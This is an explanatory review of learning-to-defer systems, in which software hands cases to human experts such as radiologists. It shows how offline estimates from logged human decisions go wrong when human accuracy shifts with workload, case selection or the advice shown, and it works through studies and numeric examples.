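# Human accuracy that changes with automation, and what it does to offline estimates of deferral

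## Deferral to a human and how its value is estimated from past records

Deferral is the passing of a case, or one step of a longer task, from a machine to a person, who then decides it. Online platforms use it in content moderation, where software filters out the obvious material and human moderators screen the rest, and researchers have built deferral systems for scoring sleep recordings and reading chest X-rays. People and software tend to fail on different cases, so a good division of the work could be more accurate than either alone. To check whether a particular division is, developers mostly use past records instead of running the system with people. They take decisions that people made under a different division of labour and calculate from them how the new arrangement would have scored. But people's accuracy can rise or fall when the work around them changes, and the estimate may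 then be unreliable.

In a breast-screening programme, for example, the mammogram is the input x, and the true answer y is cancer or no cancer. A classifier h produces the software's answer, h(x). A second component, the rejector r, takes the same input and outputs 0 if the software's answer should stand and 1 if the scan should go to a radiologist, whose decision is m. The radiologist may have information that the software lacks, such as earlier films. The rejector implements the deferral policy, the rule for which cases the software handles and which go to the radiologist. That policy is one part of a wider automation regime, the division of labour the radiologist works under, which includes which scans arrive, how many, how often, and with what advice from the software.

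Deferral in this sense gives the software authority over the scans it keeps, with no radiologist involved. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats this as the defining feature of the approach and distinguishes it from decision support, where a person decides every case and the software only supplies information.

### The loss and the best rule

The standard way to score such a system counts mistakes, whoever makes them:

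L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x))·1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x)·1(m ≠ y) ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the cases the programme will receive. Only one of the two terms counts for each scan, the first when the software keeps the scan and the second when the radiologist gets it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave the loss in this form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, and recent work such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still starts from it.

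The best rule comes from considering one scan at a time. If the software keeps scan x, it does best to give the most probable label, and its chance of error is then 1 − max P(y | x), with the maximum taken over the possible labels. If the radiologist takes the scan, the chance of error is 1 − P(m = y | x). Choosing the smaller of the two gives

r*(x) = 1 when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x), and 0 otherwise.

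The rule defers x to the person when their chance of being right on it is at least as high as the machine's. Suppose the software assigns a 70% probability to its answer on a scan of dense tissue. If radiologists get scans like that right 80% of the time, the scan should go to them. If they are right only 60% of the time, the software should answer despite its low confidence. A scan on which the software's confidence is 97% can still be worth deferring if radiologists are right on 99% of similar scans.

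The comparison can be made scan by scan only because P(m = y | x) does not depend on r. The formula treats the radiologist's accuracy on a given scan as constant, regardless of which other scans the policy sends her.

In a screening programme, the plain loss would also count a missed cancer the same as a needless recall, and it takes no account of the radiologist's time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert beat the model and every colleague throughout, the optimal assignment would send that expert every case, which no real team could manage. Developers therefore often fix the coverage, which Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, define as the percentage of cases for which the model provides the prediction without human assistance. At a coverage of 90%,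 about one scan in ten goes to a person.

### From abstaining to deferring

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than deferral. C. Chow studied them in 1957 for character recognition, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. This work led to rejection learning, a framework in which each rejection incurs a fixed loss c, so the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. The framework does not model what happens to rejected cases.

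In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) used the term learning to defer for a method that takes account of the next decision-maker when choosing which cases to pass on. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is weak on non-pigmented tumours and has low confidence in its predictions for them. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even weaker on them, the model should make the prediction itself. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every example. In one of their simulations, the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best deferring systems outperformed both because they deferred mainly on the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. Their formulation treats the human as "a fixed, unknown black-box".

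A count of errors changes in jumps, so the usual gradient methods can't minimise it directly, and developers need a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating "defer" as an extra label, so that a network with K possible answers has K + 1 outputs. Training always pushes up the output for the true answer, and it also pushes up the extra output on examples where the recorded human answer was right. They proved that the ideal minimiser of this substitute loss makes the same choices as the best rule above. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) work with the version for several experts, which compares the machine's best label with the best available person.

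The method is appealing in practice because a developer needs only a file of triples, each containing an input, the true answer and an answer some person gave in the past. The developer needs no contact with that person.

### Tasks with many steps

Much work is a series of connected steps rather than a set of separate cases. For example, an AI agent that reorganises a company's customer records can do most steps itself, but it may hand the user a step such as merging two accounts or deleting a table, and then resume. A switching policy is a deferral policy for such tasks that determines who is in control at each step.

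Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, give a formal version. At step t the system is in a state s_t, and the policy picks the controller d_t from that state and from whoever held control a moment before. The total cost adds up three things over the steps:

- the cost of the action taken in that state;
- the cost of having that controller in charge, which for a human is mostly time;
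- the cost of a switch, because each handover puts an extra mental load on the person.

Because of the last term, the policy gives the human a few long stretches of control rather than many short ones, other things being equal. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated car avoiding obstacles. For simplicity, they assumed that switching control does not change how the agents act.

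Past records are harder to use here than in screening, because a merged account changes what the agent and its user face for the rest of the job, whereas a radiologist's reading of one mammogram does not alter the next. Logs of earlier sessions contain the user's choices only in the situations those sessions reached.

### An offline evaluation from start to finish

Logged decisions are past human decisions, recorded under whatever automation was in use at the time. Offline evaluation uses them to estimate how a policy would perform, without running it on people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the field's foundational work as following this approach, learning a policy from a fixed labelled dataset and evaluating it by its prediction error at test time.

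An experiment by Mozannar and Sontag illustrates the procedure. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cat, horse and truck. CIFAR10H contains about fifty crowd workers' answers for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. Mozannar and Sontag split the test photographs randomly into halves. On one half, they trained a model to predict whether a typical annotator would get a photograph wrong, and they used its predictions to fill in the missing human results for the 50,000 training photographs. They then trained the classifier and rejector together, with a real or imputed human result for every training example.

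They then replayed the stored records on the other half. They scored the classifier's answer when the rejector kept a photograph, and an answer drawn from the stored crowd responses to that photograph when it deferred. The drawn answers were right 95.22% of the time across all photographs, while the combined system was right 96.29% of the time. The classifier kept about 52% of the photographs and was right on 99.2% of them.

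Those figures imply that the simulated annotator was right on roughly 93% of the deferred photographs, two percentage points below the annotator's overall average. The gap comes from case mix, which is the difficulty and base rates of the cases that reach the person. Photographs that are hard for a network tend to be hard for people too. The replay accounts for this because it uses recorded answers to the same photographs. But it cannot measure a regime effect, which is a change in a person's accuracy on the same cases when the automation regime changes, because the crowd workers gave their answers without a deferral system in place.

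Most evaluations also involve choosing a threshold. The rejector typically produces a score that is higher where the person seems the better choice, and cases that score above the threshold go to the person. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), a benchmark of deferral methods, divides each dataset into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For its own method, it tries different thresholds on the validation part and keeps the one with the highest system accuracy. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe the alternative for a team with limited staff, which is to fix the coverage and set the threshold at the matching percentile of the scores. Varying the threshold across its full range gives a curve of accuracy against coverage, which a manager could use to choose a staffing level.

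The last step is to report the gain, which depends heavily on the comparison. The 96.29% is about one point above the annotator's 95.22%, but only about 0.1 points above what a well-tuned network can reach by itself. Mozannar and Sontag put that figure at 96.2% on CIFAR-10 for the type of network they used. (In a related experiment, they deliberately limited the network to 90.47% because they wanted to compare methods rather than set records.) A confidence-based method they ran for comparison reached 95.09%, about the same as the annotator alone.

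Two measures keep the comparisons apart. Deferral value is the accuracy of the system with deferral minus the accuracy of the machine alone. Complementarity gain is the accuracy of human and machine together minus that of the better of the two alone. Suppose the screening programme replays 1,000 old scans, and the policy defers 200 of them. The numbers are invented:

| Correct answers | 800 scans kept | 200 scans deferred | All 1,000 |
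|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 760 | 140 | 900 (90.0%) |
| Radiologist alone | 752 | 160 | 912 (91.2%) |
| System with deferral | 760 | 160 | 920 (92.0%) |

The deferral value is 2.0 percentage points and the complementarity gain is 0.8. If the radiologist had been right on 768 of the 800 kept scans, she would have scored 92.8% alone. The complementarity gain would then be −0.8 points, while the deferral value would still be 2.0. A programme might well accept a negative complementarity gain because she now reads 200 scans instead of 1,000.

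Deferral value has a convenient form. Nothing changes on the scans that the software keeps, so the whole of it comes from the deferred ones:

deferral value = (share deferred) × (human accuracy − machine accuracy, both on deferred cases)

In the example, that is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.02. Palomba and colleagues build their analysis on the same difference, taken one case at a time. It is +1 if only the person is right, −1 if only the machine is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The machine's half of the difference is easy to get because the software can be rerun on the deferred scans at any time. The human half, the 160 correct readings, has to come from another source.

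### Where the human labels come from

The record of human decisions very often comes from crowd workers or paid annotators who labelled a dataset for another purpose. CIFAR10H, for instance, was first built to make image classifiers more robust. The same few datasets recur across studies. Pesenti and colleagues used four: CIFAR10H; chest X-rays with expert annotations; galaxy photographs with 30 human classifications each; and about 25,000 tweets, each labelled by three people as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither.

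Such labels inflate the human's measured accuracy. For the tweets, the majority vote of the three annotators serves as the truth, and *Who Should Predict?* takes one annotator at random as "the human". Wherever a majority exists, at least two of the three voted with it, so by construction the randomly drawn human has at least a two-in-three chance of being right. The benchmark's figure for human accuracy therefore partly reflects agreement among annotators.

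An organisation can instead use its own archive, such as a hospital's past readings or a lender's past decisions. These records have the large advantage of coming from the relevant people doing their real job, but they have gaps. Alves and colleagues observe that usually only one or a few of the team's experts have judged any given case, so a developer has to model what the others would have said. Outcomes can also be missing. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) studies the routing of decisions such as microloans, where the records include the profit or loss at the interest rate the lender offered but not at other rates. In screening, biopsies mostly follow recalls, so the most reliable outcomes in the archive are for the women whom the readers called back.

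Other studies simulate the expert. Madras and colleagues, citing the difficulty of obtaining real decision data, trained a second classifier to stand in for the human and gave it information that the model lacked. In a task about predicting reoffending, the simulated human had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for the model. To imitate an inconsistent person, they flipped its answers with 30% probability for one subgroup. Mozannar and Sontag used fixed rules to define their simulated experts. One was perfect on the first few categories of photograph and guessed at random on the others. Another read chest X-rays more accurately when the image showed a medical support device, on the theory that such patients have a history the doctor would know.

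*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset built for deferral research, describes flaws in both ways of simulating the human. A classifier playing the human shares the modelling bias of the classifier it should complement, so the two may agree more than a person and a machine would. A rule-based expert's skill depends on one feature at most, whereas real people err more on harder cases. Alves and colleagues responded with nine synthetic fraud analysts whose errors depend on the details of each case, and some newer simulations add fatigue. Artificial experts are still used. In their 2026 study, Montreuil and colleagues relied on synthetic experiments alongside standard datasets, with CIFAR10H supplying the recorded human answers.

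Synthetic experts are adequate for testing whether an algorithm can discover who is better at what, but they provide very little evidence about how much a hospital would gain from deferral, because the experimenter sets the person's accuracy.

Finished deferral policies are rarely tested with people. Writing in August 2026, Pesenti and colleagues found only a handful of studies on the human side of deferral, with mixed results. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people working on deferred images felt more capable and more satisfied than people given a random selection, while Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that showing people the model's prediction on a deferred case shifted their judgement towards it. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a similar criticism of research in the related field of decision support, where models of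 the human were either synthetic or fitted to old annotations. They tested their own policies on 80 live participants and let each policy adapt to its user during the study, but the person made every final decision.

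## What goes wrong in the estimate when human accuracy is not fixed

A replay of old records assumes that someone who read a scan correctly last year would also read it correctly under the new division of labour. This assumption can make the estimate wrong, because human accuracy can depend on the deferral policy, which is part of the automation regime the person works under. Human accuracy can therefore be written as a(x, π), the probability that the person decides case x correctly when the deferral policy is π.

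The logged decisions come from an earlier arrangement, π0. In a hospital archive, π0 might be a radiologist reading every scan without software. In CIFAR10H, it is a crowd worker labelling one photograph after another. An offline evaluation of π requires the human accuracy a(x, π), but the logs only provide a(x, π0), so the developer uses that instead.

### The error formula

Let b(x) be the machine's accuracy on case x, and let r(x) equal 1 when the policy defers the case and 0 otherwise. The whole deferral value comes from the deferred cases, so

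true gain = E[ r(x)·(a(x, π) − b(x)) ]

offline gain = E[ r(x)·(a(x, π0) − b(x)) ]

Subtracting one from the other removes the machine's accuracy:

offline gain − true gain = E[ r(x)·(a(x, π0) − a(x, π)) ]

The quantity on the right is zero for every case the machine keeps. Its average over all cases is therefore the share deferred, ρ, times its average over the deferred cases, δ. This gives

true gain = offline gain − ρ·δ

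Here δ is the mean drop in human accuracy on the deferred cases from the old arrangement to the new one, so it is negative if people do better than their records.

The offline gain is the share deferred, ρ, times the person's logged advantage over the machine on the deferred cases. The true gain is ρ × (logged advantage − δ), which is zero when δ equals the logged advantage. This break-even point does not depend on ρ, but ρ does determine how many points of system accuracy are gained or lost.

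Suppose a machine is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. The policy defers 200 cases on which the machine would be right 60% of the time, so the machine gets 780 of the remaining 800 right. The person's logged accuracy on the deferred cases is 80%, so the offline estimate is 780 + 160 = 940 correct decisions, a gain of 4 percentage points over the machine alone. The table gives the true result for several levels of human accuracy once the policy is in use.

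| Person's accuracy on the 200 deferred cases | δ, in points | Correct out of 1,000 | True gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −5 | 950 | 5.0 |
| 80%, as logged | 0 | 940 | 4.0 |
| 72% | 8 | 924 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 20 | 900 | 0 |
| 55% | 25 | 890 | −1.0 |

When a person achieves 72% accuracy, a tenth less than their logged accuracy, the system loses 40% of its predicted gain. A manager who watches only overall accuracy might not notice, because it falls only from the predicted 94% to 92.4%, and the sampling error on 1,000 cases is about 0.8 points. In the top row, δ is negative and the offline estimate understates the gain by one point.

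The complementarity gain can reach zero before the deferral value does. If the person working alone is right on 92% of all 1,000 cases, the offline complementarity gain is 2 points. That gain disappears when the person's accuracy on the deferred cases falls to 70%, while the deferral value is still 2 points.

A slight change in human accuracy can erase a small estimated gain from deferral. In Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiment, the combined system was about 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a well-tuned network and deferred roughly 48% of the photographs. A fall of 0.2 points in the annotators' accuracy on those photographs would cancel that gain, while a rise of one point would add almost half a point to system accuracy, several times the estimated gain.

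### When the policy and the accuracy depend on each other

A wrong figure for human accuracy also leads developers to defer the wrong cases. A developer who believes the logged 80% will defer a case on which the machine has a 75% chance of being right. If the person's real accuracy is 72%, deferring makes an error more likely. If it is 85%, the developer leaves the machine some cases that the person would decide better.

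Correcting the figure for human accuracy once may not be enough. The new figure changes the threshold, which changes the cases sent to the person, and their accuracy may shift again. The developer then has to compare whole policies, because the best choice for one case depends on which other cases go to the person.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives a specific form of a(x, π), in which accuracy depends on how many cases the person has already handled in a session. Only deferred cases count. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. In a session of 100 cases, one example curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five deferred cases, falls past 85% after 37 or 38 and ends near 70%.

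On that curve, a person who takes all 100 cases is right on about 81% of them, while a person who takes only 30 is right on about 95%. An estimate based on logs from people who handled every case would therefore understate the accuracy of a policy that defers only 30, with a δ of about −14 points. An estimate based on logs from short sessions would overstate the accuracy of a policy that keeps people busy all day. Zhang and colleagues assumed this curve based on psychological research and tested their method on simulated people, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the size of its effect.

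Mou and colleagues take the smaller step of letting accuracy vary with time alone, measured by a case's position in the working session. With accuracy curves from three CIFAR10H annotators, their time-aware policies beat a standard policy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. But an annotator in that model is just as accurate at step 40 after three deferred photographs as after thirty, so the policy still has no influence on accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes tests with experts who drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. Its algorithm learns while the system is running, which isn't possible for a developer who has only a file of old decisions. Montreuil and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover changes in expert behaviour.

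### Why reweighting the logs does not help

The standard remedy for logs that contain the wrong mix of cases is to count some records more heavily than others, so that the mix matches the one the new policy would produce.

Suppose the person in the worked example once decided all 1,000 cases and was right on 95% of the 800 easier ones and 80% of the 200 harder ones, or 92% overall. A developer who used 92% as the accuracy on deferred cases would greatly overestimate it. Counting only the harder cases gives 80%, which is correct for that mix.

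No weights based on the cases will bring the estimate down to 72%. Reweighting turns an average of a(x, π0) over the old cases into one over the new cases, but leaves π0 unchanged. It corrects for which cases the person saw, but every record still comes from someone in the state that the old regime produced, whether rested, rushed, practised or bored.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, work with records of treatment choices, and their formula is limited because it assumes that the way doctors decide does not change. For patients whom the policy gives to the algorithm, they divide each logged outcome by the probability that the doctor would choose that treatment, so rare choices count for more. For patients who stay with the doctor, they use the logged outcomes unchanged. In a version with several doctors, they also adjust for which doctor saw which patients,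 but they keep the same assumption.

Gao and Yin study a different source of error, which is information that doctors use but don't record. In their toy example, a treatment helps half of the patients, the other half do better without it, and the doctor can partly tell them apart. The doctor's choices yield an average benefit of 1.2. Treating everyone would yield 1.0, but reweighting the logs gives an estimate of 1.6, because the treated patients in the logs were mostly those whom the treatment helps. The error overstates the algorithm's benefit, so an offline comparison would undervalue the doctor. Gao and Yin bound how far the hidden information could have shifted the doctor's choices. Their bounds account for unrecorded facts about patients, but assume that the doctor keeps making decisions in the same way.

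Reweighting could do more if the logs spanned several regimes, such as busy and quiet days. An analyst could then treat workload as another feature of the case. This would help only with workloads that appear in the logs, and only if the busy and quiet days were otherwise similar.

### Interference between cases

Many causal methods rest on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Part of this assumption is that one case's outcome does not depend on how the other cases are assigned. For a radiologist, this would mean that her decision on the fortieth scan is the same whether or not the previous thirty-nine were also assigned to her. Gao and Yin adopt the assumption explicitly, as do Palomba and colleagues in a footnote.

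Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show how easily the assumption of fixed human accuracy fails. They study advice, where a judge decides every case and sees a risk score in some of them, but their reasoning also applies to deferral. Their main example is an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, only in even-numbered cases. The researchers running the experiment compared those cases with the odd-numbered ones.

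In Raji and Liu's model, the judge has a default decision for each case. When the score points to a different decision, the judge follows it with probability J. They let J depend on the judge's earlier cases in three ways:

- J rises with the share of cases in which the judge has seen a score.
- J falls as the judge sees more high-risk scores, because the judge has limited capacity to respond to them.
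- J falls as the judge sees the score make more mistakes.

They prove that SUTVA fails if J moves in one direction with the earlier assignments and the judge's default sometimes differs from the recommendation. Two cases with the same facts and the same score can then end differently because of what the judge saw before.

The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Raji and Liu compare two experimental designs, each with two identical judges. In the case-level design, each judge sees the score in half of their cases. In the judge-level design, one judge sees it in every case and the other in none. As an invented example for their formulas, suppose that J starts at 0.5 and that following the recommendations would mean detaining people 20 percentage points more often than the judges would by default.

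If J rises by 0.4 times the share of cases with a score (the exposure model), it settles at 0.7 in the case-level design and 0.9 for the fully exposed judge. The score then appears to raise detention by 14 points in the case-level design and 18 in the judge-level design. If J instead falls by 0.4 times the share of cases with a high-risk score (the capacity model), and half of the scores are high, the apparent increase is 8 points in the case-level design and 6 in the judge-level design. A court that plans to show the score in every case needs the judge-level figure, which the case-level experiment would understate under the exposure model and overstate under the capacity model.

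The Dane County researchers tested for spillover between cases and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu explain why that test could miss the problem. It varies the order of the cases, but the judge sees a score in half of them regardless, so after enough cases J settles at the level that corresponds to one half. The data then contain almost no variation in J for the test to detect. Logs from any steady arrangement have the same weakness. A radiologist who has read every scan for ten years may leave a very consistent record, but that record is little help in predicting how she would do if she read only a fifth of the scans.

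Raji and Liu also reassigned the real Dane County cases to simulated judges. Changing the pattern of exposure altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Because they assumed how the judges would respond, the simulation shows how much the choice of design could matter, but not how real judges behave.

A policy can also affect human accuracy through the deferred case itself, for instance when the case comes with the machine's opinion. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies a machine that advises a person and never observes what that person would have done with different advice. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the loss from learning how to advise grows with the square root of the number of advice policies under consideration,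 which is roughly the loss from trying the policies one by one.

### How errors build up over many steps

In a job with many steps, a small change in accuracy per step can have a large effect on the chance that the whole job succeeds. Suppose the agent that reorganises a company's customer records hands the user 20 steps, such as merging accounts, and one wrong merge spoils the job. If the user errs on 1% of steps, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%. If the user errs on 3%, the chance falls to 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%.

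A small rise in the human error rate can also turn a gain from deferral into a loss. Suppose the agent would err on 2% of those steps and so complete 67% of jobs by itself. An offline estimate that assumes a 1% human error rate shows a gain of 15 percentage points from handing the steps to a human. If the true rate is 3%, handing them over lowers the completion rate by 12 points.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. More jobs succeed if the user can undo a merge, or if the mistakes cluster in a few sessions. Compounding can also make the estimate too low. If a user's logged error rate is 3% but they err on only 1% of steps under the new policy, they would complete 82% of jobs instead of the predicted 54%.

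A new switching policy can lead to situations that were rare in the logs and can change what the person does in familiar ones. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, begin training on records of people working alone. To correct for the new situations, they divide the probability of an action under the new controller by its probability under the human. When the controller is the human, the two probabilities are equal by construction, so the ratio is 1 and the logged behaviour enters the estimate unchanged.

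Straitouri and colleagues write that switching adds mental load, so human behaviour "may worsen in ways that are difficult to anticipate from historical human data". They therefore add a second stage of training in which the human and the machine share control, though they tested the method only in a synthetic driving task. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assumed that switching leaves behaviour unchanged. They acknowledge in their conclusion that people often violate this assumption, but believe their results would extend to people whose behaviour changes smoothly.

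### Other causes of an inflated estimate

An offline estimate can be too high even when human accuracy is fixed. One common cause is choosing the best of many thresholds and reporting its score on the same cases, because the highest score is partly due to luck. In the worked example, suppose that only the person is right on 60 of the deferred cases and only the machine is right on 20. The estimated gain of 4 points then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If a developer compares 20 policies of equal true value with independent errors, the best one will look about 1.7 points better than it is. Neighbouring thresholds defer mostly the same cases, so searching over thresholds usually inflates the estimate less.

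Palomba and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate test cases. Because they tested 665 hypotheses across datasets, methods and coverage levels, they also required a p-value below about 0.000075 for significance. Neither precaution affects δ, because the human answers in the test set come from the same regime as the rest.

The cases themselves may change, as when a clinic buys a new scanner or starts to screen younger women. Reweighting is suitable here if the logs contain some cases of every kind. Gao and colleagues use an outlier detector to route unfamiliar cases to people, on the grounds that people often adapt better than algorithms. This may well be sensible, but it gives people a more unusual mix of cases than the one in the logs, which could introduce a δ of its own.

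Using the same people's answers to measure human accuracy and to build the true labels also inflates the estimate, as happened with the tweets. The galaxy photographs that Palomba and colleagues used have the same flaw, with 30 annotators instead of three, although deferral still reduced accuracy on the photographs at coverages below 70%.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) describes a company that trains a diagnostic model on doctors' past diagnoses and judges it by how well it matches those same doctors. Once the model is in use, it influences their diagnoses, which are used to train the next version, so a bad model could make both the diagnoses and later models progressively worse. An independent source of truth, such as a biopsy, would correct the labels, but the doctors' recorded decisions would still date from before the new model was in use.

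### What a causal analysis can identify

Palomba and colleagues treat evaluation as a causal question, asking how much deferring cases to a person improves the system's accuracy. The answer depends on which predictions the analyst can see.

If the analyst can rerun the machine on the deferred cases, the effect of deferral is the average difference between human and machine accuracy on those cases. At 90% coverage, Palomba and colleagues found an effect of about 27 points for CIFAR10H and 30 points for the hate-speech tweets. For chest X-rays at 80% coverage, the effect was 21 points overall and 26 points among male patients, but they could not distinguish it from zero among female patients.

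In other settings, the data may include the machine's answers only for the cases it kept and the person's only for the cases it deferred. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Suppose a policy defers every case with a score of at least 0.60. Cases at 0.59 and 0.61 should be nearly alike, but the machine decides the first and a doctor decides the second. If the machine is right 70% of the time just below the cutoff and doctors are right 78% of the time just above it, deferral raises accuracy by 8 percentage points for cases at the cutoff.

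The comparison is valid only if neither the machine's accuracy nor the doctors' would jump at the cutoff for some other reason. Palomba and colleagues suggest several checks, such as looking for jumps at false cutoffs, but note that nobody can test the assumption directly. They say it could fail if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. On the real datasets, most of their estimates at the cutoff were statistically indistinguishable from zero, partly because few cases lie close to the cutoff.

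Both methods identify an effect in the regime that produced the data. This is a considerable strength on a live system, where the doctors are working under π, so their answers reflect a(x, π) and the δ error disappears. But in Palomba and colleagues' experiments, the human answers came from stored annotations, so the effects they report apply to π0.

The trouble returns as soon as someone wants to change the policy. Palomba and colleagues reason that system accuracy should be highest where the effect at the cutoff is close to zero. A positive effect would then be a reason to defer more cases. That follows only if human accuracy on the cases already deferred stays the same. For a small change in the threshold, the full expression is

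change in gain = (extra share deferred) × (effect at the cutoff) + ρ × (change in human accuracy on the cases already deferred)

The discontinuity identifies only the effect of deferral at the cutoff. Suppose the policy already defers 200 of 1,000 cases and the effect at the cutoff is 8 percentage points. Deferring ten more cases should then add 0.8 correct decisions. If the longer queue lowers the person's accuracy on the other 200 by half a point, the system makes one fewer correct decision on those cases and 0.2 fewer overall. If the extra practice raises that accuracy by half a point, the total gain is 1.8 correct decisions, more than twice the estimate.

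Palomba and colleagues propose learning about other thresholds by combining data from similar experts who worked with different cutoffs, such as content moderators who receive different amounts of material. But those moderators also work under different conditions. If the busier group is less accurate, its members may be doing worse only on the extra cases, or the longer queue may be making them less accurate on all cases. The comparison alone cannot separate these explanations. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

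## How the selection of cases changes human accuracy

A deferral policy can change a person's accuracy just by choosing which cases reach them. Deferred cases are often harder, and analysts can use old records to adjust for that difference in case mix. But they cannot use those records to detect a regime effect, where the policy changes how a person judges the same case. For example, a radiologist may read a scan differently because of the other scans around it, or because she knows the software passed it to her.

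### Cases that suit the person

Deferred cases are not always harder for people. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) built a system to classify distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. One network classified each photograph, a second predicted whether a person would classify it correctly, and the system delegated the photograph to a person when the second network was more confident. The 196 online participants each labelled 20 photographs. Two groups received delegated photographs, but only one of them knew it. A control group received a random selection from the whole test set.

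Participants who knew about the delegation were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who did not know and 67.1% for the control group. The AI would have been right on 60% of the delegated photographs. Human and AI together reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone, which implies that the system delegated about one photograph in six.

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improves human performance. But the control group labelled a different set of photographs, and the policy had chosen the delegated ones because people tend to label them correctly. This difference in photographs could account for most or all of the gap in accuracy. By chance, three or four of each control participant's 20 photographs would have come from the delegated set, and the dataset also includes labels from 145 crowd workers. Either source would allow a comparison on the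 same photographs, but Hemmer and colleagues do not report one.

They attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do a task. It averaged about 5.3 out of 7 in the delegation groups and 4.6 in the control group. However, participants rated their confidence after labelling the photographs, and people who have just labelled an easier set would naturally feel more capable.

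The comparison between the two delegation groups is cleaner because they differed only in what they knew. Their results differed by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly four points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect of that knowledge.

The benefit of good selection probably extends to other tasks in which people and software fail on different cases. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, an abstract about similar image experiments, reports that delegation worked best when the AI handed over images it was uncertain about. People who chose what to hand to the AI did worse because they misjudged which images were hard. An offline evaluation could predict this kind of gain, because it comes from case mix. Hemmer and colleagues provide much less evidence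 about behaviour. Their task took ten minutes and needed no expertise, and they caution that experts may react differently, for instance by wanting more control.

### Telling people that the machine deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, kept the images the same and changed what people knew about them. People had to decide whether pictures from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras) in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten did not, because wind or heat can also trigger the cameras. Animals that are distant or camouflaged are easy to miss.

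Their system gave each image a score between 0 and 1 and deferred those in a band of scores where the model was unreliable. They chose a band that covered about 1% of images, which they estimated would cut human work from 302 hours a month to about three. The system deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

Bondi and colleagues selected 80 deferred images so that the model was right on exactly half. Each of 198 online participants judged all 80 images, 20 under each of four messages. The messages varied in whether they mentioned that the model had deferred and whether they showed its prediction. Participants did not know that the model had deferred every image.

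| Average accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. When the prediction was hidden, telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy was lowest when participants saw only the prediction and the model was wrong, at 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

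Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised human accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people already agreed with the model. Without any message, people agreed with it on 69.6% of the images it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. If those two effects held for any mix of images, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred images. A policy that defers the model's least reliable cases will often leave the model's accuracy on deferred images below that level.

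In the historical labels, which include many easy images, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. Paid online participants were right 58.4% of the time on 80 images, a balanced selection of the hardest ones. This drop is not evidence of a regime effect, because the images and the people both differed. The volunteers' consensus also supplied the true answers, which inflates their measured accuracy. An offline evaluation would use the volunteers' accuracy on those 80 images, which Bondi and colleagues do not report.

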